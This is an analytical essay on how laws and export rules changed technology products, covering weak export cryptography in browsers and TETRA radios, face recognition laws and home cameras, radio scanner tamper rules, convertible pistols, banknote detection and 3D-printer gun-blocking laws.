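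*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4 per cent of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable, as were 3.4 per cent of all HTTPS servers with trusted certificates. Most of the computation needed to break a Diffie-Hellman exchange depends on a large prime number that servers can share, and an attacker has to do that computation only once per prime. About 92 per cent of the popular sites that accepted export keys used one of two 512-bit primes, largely because server software came with them built in. After a week of computation on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

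Browser makers closed both flaws without waiting for every server operator. For FREAK, they fixed the software to reject keys it had not requested. For Logjam, they made browsers refuse short Diffie-Hellman keys, and Google Chrome later dropped that form of key exchange altogether. Researchers also told operators to disable the export methods. The Censys figures suggest that many did, though the most popular sites barely changed. The sharp fall elsewhere may be due to large hosting companies each changing thousands of servers at once.

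Updating a browser did not fix other vulnerable software. Censys warned that mobile apps and embedded systems could remain vulnerable if their makers did not update the TLS library inside them. Some antivirus programs also intercepted users' connections, which exposed them even when their browsers were safe.

Adrian and colleagues blame the export rules directly. The designers chose key sizes that only the NSA was supposed to be able to break, and two decades of better computers and algorithms let many others break them too. The rules did not make the programming errors inevitable, and a more careful protocol could have prevented the downgrades. But an attacker can downgrade a connection to a weak mode only if that mode exists, and this one existed because of a law aimed at foreign customers, although by 2015 it endangered American users as well.

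### The TETRA police-radio cipher

European standards bodies also weakened encryption for export. Police forces and other users in more than 100 countries have adopted TETRA, a 1995 radio standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It originally had four encryption methods, all with nominal 80-bit keys. One was for European emergency services and another for emergency services elsewhere, subject to export approval. A third, TEA1, was for general use. Its users include railways, pipelines and electricity networks, along with some police and military forces outside Europe.

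ETSI kept the methods secret, and manufacturers had to sign non-disclosure agreements to see them. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted three of the methods from Motorola radio software and found that TEA1 compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it (*All cops are broadcasting*, 2023). A single gaming graphics card could try every 32-bit key in 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

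Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter that TEA1 "wouldn't be exportable" with the full strength of an 80-bit key. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, he also said that some western European companies had failed to get permission to sell the stronger export cipher and had to supply TEA1. Crypto Museum cites one of the cipher's developers, who likewise said that export approval required the shorter key.

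Murgatroyd thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to believe, since Doligez completed a search for a 40-bit key in 1995, and a 32-bit key has only 1/256 as many possible values. Midnight Blue, the Dutch security firm where Meijer and his colleagues worked, answered the claim by running its attack on a 1998 laptop.

ETSI (2023) denied that the weakness was a backdoor, saying that export regulations determine the strength of the encryption. But the regulations do not explain the secrecy. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that a cipher with a publicly stated 32-bit key would also have complied. Buyers could then have judged the risk. Instead, the manufacturers and probably some governments knew about the weakness, but many customers did not. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have A Backdoor Hidden In Encrypted Police And Military Radios*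 (2023) cites a leaked 2006 US diplomatic cable that described the encryption in Italian TETRA radios for Iran as "less than 40-bits".

Midnight Blue found no hard evidence that anyone had exploited TEA1, but passive eavesdropping leaves no trace. The firm says attackers could also forge commands to equipment such as circuit breakers in electrical substations. Murgatroyd disputed this, arguing that TETRA's authentication makes sending false messages much harder than reading genuine ones.

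TEA1 is harder to withdraw than the export modes in browsers. A browser that drops a weak method can usually use a stronger one that the server already supports. To change ciphers, a TETRA network has to replace or update every radio, with no secure transition period, and Meijer and colleagues expect this to be infeasible for many operators. They also found no way to repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing radios.

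The usual advice is to add end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's radio and unscrambles it only on the recipient's. ETSI had endorsed this as a remedy for the original weakness, Schneier notes in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*. In 2025 the same researchers examined an end-to-end encryption product from the radio maker Sepura and found a variant that cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to WHY2025 (2025), the programme of a Dutch hacker conference. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that export control was apparently the reason again, and that customers had not been clearly told.

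ETSI has also introduced three replacement ciphers. It first kept them secret on governments' advice, but ETSI (2023) announced in November that it would publish all of TETRA's radio encryption methods. Outside cryptographers have since reported that TEA7, one of the replacements, has a weakness similar to TEA1's. Publication lets buyers discover such a weakness before they choose a radio, but operators that already depend on TEA1 still have to pay to replace it.

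## What face recognition laws changed in cameras, phones and police software

Export controls led browser companies to keep two editions of one program. State and city laws on face recognition put home-camera makers in a similar position within the United States, but these companies can comply more easily because much of the recognition runs on their servers. They can sell the same camera everywhere and disable the function at certain addresses. Phone makers have instead kept face data on the customer's device, and some suppliers of police software now track people without using their faces.

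### What Illinois, Texas and Portland require

The Illinois and Texas laws regulate how companies make faceprints, the numerical descriptions of faces that software uses to recognise people. In Illinois, a company must tell a person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and then get their written consent. Illinois also requires companies that possess faceprints to publish a schedule for destroying them, and forbids selling them even if the person agrees.

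Texas requires notice and consent too, but the consent need not be in writing. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has specified since January 2026 that a photograph on the internet does not by itself amount to consent unless the person in it made it public. It also exempts AI systems that companies develop or use to prevent fraud, harassment and other illegal activity.

Portland, Oregon, bans private entities from using face recognition in places of public accommodation, such as shops, hotels and other businesses open to the public, even with consent. The ban, set out in the City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, does not cover private homes.

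| | Illinois | Texas | Portland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | Written notice and release before collection | Notice and consent before commercial capture | No private use in places open to the public |
| Who may sue | Anyone aggrieved by a violation | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a material violation |
| Amount | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual damages if higher | Up to $25,000 per violation | $1,000 per day, or actual damages if higher |
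| Main exceptions | Government agencies and their contractors, many financial institutions | Voiceprints held by banks, many AI security systems | Unlocking one's own devices, face detection in social media, legal obligations |

*Face Forward*, by Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues, explains that Illinois residents can sue even if a scan did them no practical harm. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan was a separate violation. Under that rule, an employee who scanned a finger four times a day for 250 days could claim $1 million at the lower rate of $1,000 per violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated that its workers' claims could exceed $17 billion.

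The August 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery, which reduced that employee's claim to $1,000. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

The amendment helps employers much more than makers of doorbell cameras. A time clock scans the same few workers thousands of times, while a doorbell camera scans many different people, each of whom could still sue.

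### Region locks on home cameras

Ring, Amazon's home-security company, launched a feature called Familiar Faces in December 2025. Customers who turn it on can name up to 50 people and get alerts such as "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". To recognise Chris, the system has to check the face of everyone who comes close enough, including postal workers and children selling cookies.

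In response to questions the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sent before the launch, Ring wrote that the recognition happens "in the cloud, not on the device", so the company's own servers handle the strangers' faceprints. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone besides the camera's owner, Ring replied that it expects customers to obey the law and that the app reminds them they may need consent. Ring also said that it does not use the face data to train its algorithms and could not find every camera that had detected a given person.

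Ring says on its help page *Familiar Faces* that this face recognition feature is not available in Illinois, Texas, Portland or Quebec "due to specific legislation". Cost and technical difficulty cannot explain why the feature is missing in Illinois, because Ring offers it in most of the United States.

But Ring has not locked the feature in every place with a relevant law. EFF counts at least 16 states with general privacy laws that often require opt-in consent for biometric data. It says Maryland's law essentially prohibits companies from collecting such data from bystanders, yet Ring has not locked the feature there. Ring has locked it in Illinois and Texas, the two states where technology companies have paid the largest settlements. Facebook paid $650 million in Illinois, and its parent company, Meta, later paid $1.4 billion in Texas. The likelihood and size of a penalty therefore seem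 to matter more than whether a law requires consent. Differences in wording may also matter. For example, Washington's 2017 biometric law excludes data derived from photographs and video.

Google's Nest cameras have a similar feature, which the company withholds only in Illinois. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* says that state legislation "may affect" its use and that Google disabled it "as a precaution". In 2022 a customer using the name Darkeclipse asked Google to restore the feature, arguing that the Illinois law concerned selling data and that nobody expects privacy in public. Google's staff refused. The law forbids selling the data, but it also requires a release before the data is collected and makes no exception for public places.

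Google apparently sees less risk for Nest cameras in Texas, even though it paid the state $1.375 billion to settle a lawsuit that covered face data from those cameras. Google said the settlement did not require any new product changes (Michigan Public, 2025). It has been more cautious with its photo service. 9to5Google reports that in both Illinois and Texas, Google withholds a tool for editing pictures by typed or spoken request, apparently because the tool relies on grouping photos by face.

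Wyze, which sells inexpensive cameras, first locked its Friendly Faces feature in Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec, and later expanded its list of restricted places to eleven. Wyze's *Friendly Faces Troubleshooting* now says the feature is "strictly prohibited" in Illinois and has limited functions in the other ten, including Texas, Oregon and Quebec. Under Wyze's *Supplemental Terms of Service for Friendly Faces*, customers in some places can register a person only by having them stand in front of the camera, not by naming a face from old footage.

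Registering faces in person is a more precise response to these laws than switching the feature off. Someone who poses for the camera at least knows about the registration, and the household keeps a function it pays for. But the camera still scans strangers, so in-person registration solves the consent problem only under laws that, like Washington's 2017 act, apply when a company stores a face in a database for later matching.

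The locks in Portland probably go further than the law requires. The city's ban excludes private residences, where most doorbell cameras are. But a doorbell can also film the street, and a camera maker may not know whether a camera is in a house or a shop. Blocking the feature throughout the city avoids having to find out, but it also excludes households that could probably have used the feature legally.

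A region lock also depends on where the camera is, so Ring's Illinois lock doesn't protect someone from Chicago who visits a friend in Indiana. PimEyes, a website that searches the internet for pictures of a given face, shows how large this gap can be. It withdrew from Illinois because of the state's law but kept residents' pictures in its database, according to Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*. Five residents sued. Their lawyer looked for the company or its chief executive in Georgia, Dubai and Belize but never served the papers, and the case ended after almost two years.

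In June 2026 a Virginia resident, Charles Sigwalt, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle. He says Ring cameras collected his face data when he visited friends and relatives, and he wants to represent others in the same position. The complaint, Hecht Partners' *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), argues that the lock shows Ring "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws" but chooses not to elsewhere.

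The lock shows that Ring can disable the feature by location, and so could disable it everywhere. It does not show that Ring could run the feature with every visitor's consent, or that Ring had a legal duty to switch it off in Virginia, whose privacy law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Sigwalt's stronger point is that Ring knew some states considered this kind of scanning unlawful without consent. If courts accept his argument, obeying a strict state's law could increase a company's legal risk in other states. Some companies might then drop such features nationally, while others might become less willing to lock them anywhere.

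### Keeping the faceprint on the phone

Apple's Face ID lets people unlock a phone by looking at it. The phone projects more than 30,000 invisible dots onto the face to map its depth, takes an infrared image, and converts both into a mathematical representation. It stores this in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone, and compares it with the face of anyone who later tries to unlock the phone.

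Three users sued Apple in Illinois in 2021 because it had not obtained written consent for their face data or published a policy for destroying it. They argued that Apple possessed the data because it owned the software, could update it remotely and did not let users inspect what was stored. The Appellate Court of Illinois rejected this argument in *Barnett v. Apple Inc* (2022) because it "equates the product with the company".

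The Illinois act does not define possession, so the court used the ordinary meaning of having control. Users had that control because they decided whether to turn Face ID on, the data stayed on their phones, and they could delete it at any time. The court also found that Apple had not collected the data, because collecting means gathering things from many people into one place, and these records stayed on millions of separate devices. The judges considered the phone a tool with which users capture their own faces.

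A federal trial court had let a similar case, *Hazlitt v. Apple*, proceed the year before. It concerned the Photos app, which scans a user's pictures and groups them by person. The plaintiffs said that users could neither turn the scanning off nor delete the faceprints. The judges in *Barnett* distinguished the case partly because they understood Apple to keep those faceprints in its own databases. Later descriptions of *Hazlitt* place the databases on users' devices, so the two designs were more alike than the *Barnett* opinion suggests, and the remaining difference was whether users could refuse.

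In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit decided that this difference was not essential. Samsung's Gallery app also groups photographs by face, and the plaintiffs said they could not disable it. The opinion, published by FindLaw as *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, holds that the act applies only if a company has some control over the data, not just the software. The judges compared the phone to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face onto paper, because the prism's manufacturer does not possess the portraits.

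The plaintiffs pointed out that users could back up their photos to Samsung's servers, and argued that the face data probably went with them. The court called this speculation, since the complaint gave no facts to support it. Nor was the court persuaded by a line in Samsung's privacy policy saying the company "may collect" biometric data. The judges acknowledged that customers know much less than Samsung about how its software works, but still expected them to find evidence before suing. A company could therefore benefit from keeping its design obscure.

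WLF (2026), a commentary by defence lawyers for the Washington Legal Foundation, advises companies to create and store face data only on the user's device and to give up any ability to access, modify or use it. The lawyers also recommend letting users disable the feature and delete the data, although Samsung won its case without offering either option. Vendors of AI call software can respond to California's capability test in much the same way.

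The ruling does not bind Illinois courts, because a federal court deciding a question of state law can only predict what the state's supreme court would say. The judges also assumed, without deciding, that Samsung's face templates fall within the act. In February 2026 the same appeals court heard a case about cameras inside Hyundai cars. Bott (2026) reports in *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* that one judge suggested asking the state's supreme court about control.

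Ring could not use this defence with its current design, because it processes and stores face data on its servers. Google might be able to use it. *Learn about familiar face detection* says newer Nest cameras keep the data in their internal memory, although Google uses the cloud for "cleanup". A plaintiff would want to know what this cleanup involves. Google adopted the Illinois lock before the Samsung decision, and may now have less reason to keep it on the newer cameras.

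On-device processing gives people some real privacy and companies a legal defence. A thief who breaks into one phone gets one household's faceprints, and nobody can search a central database to trace a person across thousands of cameras. But it does little for people who do not want a friend's phone to recognise them. The *Barnett* court could say that users captured their own faces, whereas Samsung's app also makes templates of friends and passers-by. The act's definition of a private entity includes "any individual", so the phone's owner might in theory need their written consent. Few people would sue a relative over holiday photographs, so these faceprints have very little protection in practice.

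### How San Francisco's ban caught ordinary phones

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance was aimed at police surveillance, but it also covered Face ID, which verifies an iPhone's owner to unlock the phone. The ordinance prohibited city departments from obtaining, keeping or using face recognition technology, which it defined as an automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person from their face. When departments listed their equipment to comply, officials realised that many employees already carried iPhones with Face ID built in.

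The ordinance prohibited having face recognition technology as well as using it, so phones with Face ID violated it even with the feature switched off. Replacing the phones would have cost money without reducing surveillance. In December 2019 the city's supervisors amended the ordinance to let departments have devices with built-in face recognition if they needed the other functions and had no viable alternative. Employees still could not use the face feature and had to unlock their phones with passcodes.

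The city changed its law and its employees' settings, so Apple did not have to change the iPhone. Later laws included exceptions from the start. Portland's ban on private use exempts people unlocking their own or their employer's devices, and its separate ban on city use has a similar exception for staff, according to Digital Watch's *Portland city (USA) introduces restrictions on facial recognition technology*. The city ban also lets staff use software that detects faces in order to blur them before releasing a recording. Feigelson and colleagues report that Baltimore exempted security systems that protect a device or a location.

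Portland's exceptions separate functions that use similar technology for different purposes. Software can find and blur a face in a picture without identifying the person. Unlocking a phone compares one face with its owner's, while searching for a suspect may compare one face with millions. A ban on "face recognition" that does not distinguish among these tasks can prohibit blurring, which protects privacy, along with surveillance.

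### Tracking people by clothes and build

Police software can also follow people without analysing their faces. The American video-analysis company Veritone sells Track, which searches footage by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. An officer can select a man with a red backpack in one recording, and the software looks for similar people in others. The officer checks the suggestions and builds a timeline of where the man went. By 2025 Track had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had begun using it.

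The bans clearly influenced this product. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, has described it as a way to help find suspects where the law does not allow tracking by face. But there are other reasons to buy it, since cameras often film people from behind or with their faces covered. Google's Nest cameras also use body size and clothing colour to help recognise someone whose face is not visible.

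Software that searches for people by clothing or physical description generally falls outside the legal definitions. San Francisco's ordinance covers identification based on a face, so it does not cover a search for a coat. The Illinois act, which does not apply to police, excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour from its definition of biometric identifiers.

Clothes are less reliable than faces for identifying people. A suspect can change his jacket, and a search for someone in a dark suit will return many wrong people in a business district. Software that searches by clothing also gives no name, whereas a face search can match a stranger to a police photograph taken years earlier. Officers can still use the clothing search to find the name indirectly, for example by following the person to a parked car with a visible number plate.

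Searching by clothing undermines some bans more than others, depending on their purpose. Portland's ordinance mainly cites face recognition's higher error rates for women and people of colour, and its threat to privacy. A clothing search avoids errors in matching faces, though it can make other errors. It does much less to protect privacy, because police can still reconstruct a person's movements across a city. The American Civil Liberties Union has criticised Track for this reason.

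### Matches from other agencies and private cameras

Police in cities with bans have also asked other agencies to run face searches for them. San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the 2019 ban, according to a summary the department gave the city's supervisors. None produced a match. In Austin, Texas, police received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring department after the city restricted the technology in 2020.

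San Francisco's ordinance covers information obtained from face recognition as well as the technology itself, so an officer cannot avoid it by asking a colleague in another city to run a search. The Tenth Amendment Center points out that Portland's city ban forbids agencies from directing outsiders to use the technology on their behalf. These rules are hard to enforce because an officer can make a request by email, and the public may not hear about it for years, if at all.

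New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow searches for specific suspects in serious crimes. Meanwhile, a private non-profit called Project NOLA ran more than 200 cameras that compared passing faces with a list of wanted people and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police superintendent suspended the automatic alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they complied with the city's rules.

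In this case the restriction may have made oversight worse. A police department that runs its own system has to buy it, keep records and answer to elected officials, but a private group has fewer such duties. A law that regulates only official equipment still lets police rely on a private group's system, unless it also restricts what they may accept from others.

Home cameras could become another such network. Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring's new facial recognition feature* reports that more than 2,000 law enforcement agencies had partnered with Ring by 2022. Ring later stopped police from requesting footage through its app, though it still responds to warrants and emergency requests. The company says it cannot search its cameras for a person, but it has a feature that uses neighbours' cameras to find lost dogs. EFF worries that police could one day use something similar to look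 for people.

### What the laws prevented and what they displaced

The clearest achievement of these laws is that companies scan fewer faces. Ring does not run Familiar Faces on cameras in Illinois or Texas, which together have about 44 million residents. Facebook went much further. In November 2021, months after a court approved its Illinois settlement, it shut down its face recognition system worldwide and said it would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. Facebook attributed the decision to public concern and uncertain regulation, so the Illinois law was probably one of several causes. The company has since brought back face recognition for some purposes.

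The Illinois act also restricted Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face search engine for police. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to most private businesses nationwide and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. Police in other states could remain customers. The database still existed after the settlement, but fewer people could search it.

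The financial results have been less satisfactory for the people in the pictures. Adam Schwartz of EFF says laws need to change companies' behaviour, and the legal scholar Michael Karanicolas told Michigan Public that private lawsuits can do this, even though class members often get little while their lawyers get rich. *AI Privacy Settlement Vacated, Remanded For Lack Of Separate Class Counsel* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit rejected a settlement with the owner of a huge photo database, apparently Clearview, because class members from most of the country had no separate lawyer when the money was divided.

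Critics of the laws are right that some people have lost useful features. A household in Chicago cannot get named alerts from Ring even if every regular visitor would sign a release. The loss may be small for someone expecting a parcel, but larger for a blind person who wants to know who is at the door. Much of the loss comes from how companies built the features. A camera that recognised faces on the device and gave its maker no access to the data would have a good defence in Illinois after the Samsung ruling, though it would still scan strangers who had not agreed.

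There is less evidence for the claim that the bans only moved surveillance elsewhere. Fewer than 20 outside searches are known in San Francisco and Austin, while New York's police, who were under no such ban, used face recognition about 22,000 times between 2016 and 2019. New York is much larger, and other cities may have made searches that nobody disclosed, but the difference is too great for displacement to account for most of it. Project NOLA and the spread of clothing searches are more serious because they can operate continuously and on a large scale. They undermine the aim of stopping police from following people more than the aim of stopping software from misidentifying faces.

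## Products required to resist modification or refuse a task

Leaving a function out of a product achieves little if the buyer can easily put it back, as Green Bay did when it added microphones to its existing cameras. Some laws, including US rules on radio scanners and a California law on pistols, therefore require makers to build products that users cannot easily modify. Other laws require the product to recognise a prohibited task and refuse it. Copiers have long refused to copy banknotes, mostly without any law requiring it, and New York and California have now passed laws meant to stop 3D printers from making guns.

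### Radio scanners and the "readily altered" test

A radio scanner switches automatically among frequencies and stops when it finds a signal. Hobbyists use scanners to follow police, fire and aircraft radio. In the early 1990s most mobile phones transmitted calls as unencrypted analogue radio, so a scanner that covered the cellular frequencies could play them. The Wiretap Act already prohibited listening to these calls, but the police had almost no way to catch someone doing it at home.

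Companies cannot sell scanners until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorises them. In October 1992 Congress told the FCC to refuse authorisation for what the U.S. Code describes as any scanner that can receive the cellular frequencies, that the user can "readily" alter to receive them, or that can take a decoder for digital cellular calls.

The clause on alteration addressed a weakness in existing designs. Makers already blocked the cellular frequencies on some scanners, but often with a single diode on the circuit board. Owners could restore the frequencies by cutting the diode, and hobbyists shared instructions. The FCC's *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) lists examples of scanners that fail the test, such as those whose owners could restore the frequencies by clipping or adding a simple component, replacing a plug-in chip,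 or reprogramming a chip with an access code or a personal computer.

Makers generally responded by writing the gap in cellular coverage into the permanent program of the scanner's main processor, so that no single wire or code controlled it. The FCC stopped authorising non-compliant scanners in April 1993, and makers had to stop producing and importing them a year later. Anyone could still sell or use the older ones.

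### Signal rejection and tamper resistance

A scanner programmed to skip the cellular frequencies could still pick up calls because of the way most receivers work. The receiver mixes the incoming signal with one it generates itself, which produces a signal at a fixed intermediate frequency. Two incoming frequencies give the same result, one above the generated signal and one below it. A filter should remove the unwanted one, called the image, but cheap filters do this poorly. The distance between the two is:

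image distance = 2 × intermediate frequency

A scanner with an intermediate frequency of 10.7 megahertz (MHz) can also pick up signals at the image frequency, which is 21.4 MHz away from the one it is tuned to. Tuning to 900 MHz was legal, but a scanner tuned there could play a phone call at 878.6 MHz.

Cellular eavesdropping became a political issue after a Florida couple used a scanner to record a conference call among Republican leaders in December 1996. In 1999 the FCC tightened its rule, requiring scanners to reject cellular signals by at least 38 decibels, whatever frequency the user had selected. This is a power ratio of about 6,300. In open space a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a scanner that could otherwise pick up a phone mast from 8 kilometres away would have to be within about 100 metres. Designers can meet the requirement with better filters or with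 a higher intermediate frequency, which moves the image further from the selected frequency and makes it easier to remove.

The 1999 rule also required manufacturers to make the tuning, control and filtering circuits inaccessible, and to design the scanner so that any attempt to modify it for cellular reception would be likely to "render the receiver inoperable". The 1992 test was less strict and required only that modification be difficult.

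With each application, the maker must describe how it measured signal rejection, explain the features that prevent modification and assess the scanner's vulnerability. The FCC withholds circuit diagrams and similar details from the public because they would help people modify the scanners. The maker does the vulnerability assessment itself, and the rule does not require an outside laboratory to try to break the design.

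The FCC also closed gaps in its definitions. It had defined a scanner as a receiver that switches among four or more frequencies, and it lowered the minimum to two to deter makers from building scanners that stayed just below it. It also narrowed the exemption for test equipment, extended the rule to kits, and required a permanent warning label. Anyone who modifies even one scanner to receive cellular calls now counts as its manufacturer and is liable along with the company that built it.

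### Scanner rules after the end of analogue service

American phone companies could switch off their analogue networks from February 2008. Calls are now digital and encrypted, so an ordinary scanner tuned to those frequencies would pick up only noise. But the restriction has no end date. Two CustomsMobile pages show this: *Devices which interfere with radio reception* has the statute still in force in March 2026, and *Scanning receivers and frequency converters used with scanning receivers* has the FCC's rule in the regulations in spring 2025. Scanner makers still have to block the old frequencies and meet the tamper requirements, though doing so now protects almost nobody's privacy.

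The law also did not expand to cover phone calls on new frequencies. In the late 1990s a House committee considered a bill, included in a congressional report, that would have added the newer personal communications services and required the FCC to revise its rules as technology changed. The current statute still covers only the original cellular service. Encryption protected later calls more than a wider ban on scanners could have.

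A hobbyist can also buy a cheap general-purpose receiver that plugs into a computer and covers the cellular frequencies. Software does the tuning, so there is no tamper-resistant circuit to defeat. Such a receiver would have been a serious loophole in 1992, but it does little harm now that networks encrypt calls.

### California's test for convertible pistols

A semi-automatic pistol fires once each time the user pulls the trigger. Add-on devices, some of them 3D-printed, can turn certain pistols into automatic weapons. These devices have been illegal under federal and California law for decades. In October 2025 California enacted AB 1127, which also restricts sales of pistols that can be converted this way.

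The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025) explains that a pistol is legally "machinegun-convertible" if it has a cruciform trigger bar and someone can readily convert it with an add-on device, by hand or with common household tools, without further engineering or machining. The definition excludes pistols whose design shields the trigger bar, but a piece of plastic moulded into the frame is not enough to exempt a pistol.

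Because the definition depends on a specific part, a maker can be more certain of complying than if it depended only on whether a pistol can be converted. A pistol without a cruciform trigger bar falls outside the definition even if somebody later finds another way to convert it. The definition could therefore miss a new design that is just as easy to convert. The bill partly addresses this by requiring gun companies to take reasonable steps to prevent the installation and use of the add-on devices.

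Since 1 July 2026, California has barred licensed dealers from selling convertible pistols to the general public. According to CalMatters' *AB 1127* (2025), a dealer is fined for a first violation and can lose its licence for a second. A third is a crime, and the state must revoke the licence. The law does not require current owners to give up their pistols, and FOX LA's *California bans Glock-style handguns from commercial sale* notes that private sales remain legal.

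AB 1127 also makes redesign easier. California keeps a roster of handguns that dealers may sell, and a changed model would normally have to meet safety requirements introduced after the original was listed. The law waives some of these requirements for a pistol already on the roster if the maker changes only the features that made it convertible and submits it for testing before 1 January 2027. *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, published by Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the bill, says that redesigned pistols that otherwise comply with state law can return to ordinary shops.

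Glock, the Austrian company whose pistols are the main target of California's AB 1127, announced in October 2025 that it would discontinue many models and introduce a V series with changed internal parts. The timing suggests that the law contributed, but Glock said it was simplifying its range. Chicago and several states had also sued Glock over convertible pistols, so it had reasons to redesign them even without the law.

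By August 2026 Maryland, Connecticut and New York had passed similar laws, according to the Post-Journal's *Second amendment groups sue New York over 'Glock' handgun ban* (2026). New York's law applies to any semi-automatic pistol that someone can "readily" alter by hand or with common household tools so that it can become a machine gun. The National Rifle Association and other groups have sued, and critics say the law effectively bans a pistol many New York police officers carry (Vielkind, *Gun groups sue over NY law*, 2026).

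Glock has challenged the meaning of "readily" in Connecticut's ban on convertible pistols. Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague* reports the company's argument that the law should not cover its guns and is unconstitutionally vague if it does. Glock also complained that state officials would not say clearly whether certain pistols complied, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*. The complaint is reasonable because Glock has to choose a design before it knows how officials will judge it. The FCC reduced this uncertainty for scanner makers by listing examples and reviewing each model before sale.

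Courts may overturn these laws before it is clear whether redesigned pistols resist conversion. A federal judge temporarily blocked Connecticut's ban in October 2026 (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). The US Justice Department sued over California's ban on the day it took effect and also wants to end the state's roster (*DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns*, 2026). Glock sued Maryland over its ban in November (Knighton, 2026, *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*). Radio makers could not invoke a comparable constitutional right against the scanner law.

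### How copiers and image software detect banknotes

Colour copiers became good enough in the 1990s to tempt people who had never counterfeited money. Copier makers worked with central banks to make the machines recognise banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified one of the marks the machines detect, a pattern of five small rings that many countries print on their notes. A copier that detects the pattern will not make a usable copy.

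Image software uses a different method, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which detects a less visible mark in the note's design. A group of central banks developed the system and offered it free to hardware and software companies. Adobe added it to the version of Photoshop it released in 2003 at the central banks' request, without knowing exactly how it worked. Customers discovered it a few months later, when the program would not open their scans of banknotes.

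Counterfeiting is a crime, but no US law requires a copier or an image editor to detect banknotes. In the early 2000s, European officials considered making detection compulsory, but the system has remained largely voluntary. Companies had good reason to cooperate, since the central banks supplied the technology, few customers needed to copy money, and refusing risked bad publicity and perhaps a law requiring detection.

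Voluntary detection can still block lawful work. US law permits colour illustrations of banknotes if they are one-sided and much smaller or larger than real notes, and if the maker destroys the files and plates afterwards. A program that refuses to open a scanned banknote blocks these legal illustrations as well as illegal copies. Central banks offer approved images for such work, which reduces the problem, but designers have to ask for them first.

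People can avoid the check by using an older program or one without the module. Free software is one alternative, because its developers publish their code and so cannot easily include a secret detector. The central banks have published little evidence on how many counterfeits the system has prevented. It probably works best against someone who tries to copy a note on impulse and gives up when the machine refuses.

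### State laws on 3D-printed guns

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design. Designs for guns are available online, and a printed gun has no serial number for police to trace. Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, reports that US police recovered and submitted to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The federal figures do not show how many of these guns were 3D-printed.

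In 2026, New York passed the first law aimed at 3D printers themselves. Lieb reports that it could force makers to include blocking technology in printers for homes and businesses. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* lists similar bills in Washington and Colorado. California made it illegal in 2025 to help someone manufacture guns unlawfully, and its governor signed a printer law, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026.

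AB 2047 defines blocking technology broadly. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the technology must be able to keep a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or a device for converting one to automatic fire. The printer would therefore have to refuse any unchecked file, including one for a toy or a replacement hinge.

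The legislature weakened the bill considerably in July and August. The main differences between the June version and the enacted law are:

| | June 2026 version | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State performance standards | Due by 1 September 2028 | Due within 24 months of finding that an industry standard exists and shows the technology is feasible |
| Ban on selling printers without blocking | From 1 December 2029 | From one year after the state publishes its standards |
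| Detection errors | Standards must set acceptable rates but cannot demand perfection | State decides |
| Evidence from makers | A signed statement for each model that the maker has tested the blocking | State may require a similar statement |
| Disabling the blocking to make guns | A new crime | No new crime |
| Exceptions | Gun makers, police, several industries, prop studios and private resale of older printers | Printers used only for film and theatre props, plus any the state adds |

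The industry standard has to come from ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. Starting no later than July 2027, California's Justice Department must check every three months whether one exists. If it finds none by July 2029, it can stop checking, and the sales ban may never start.

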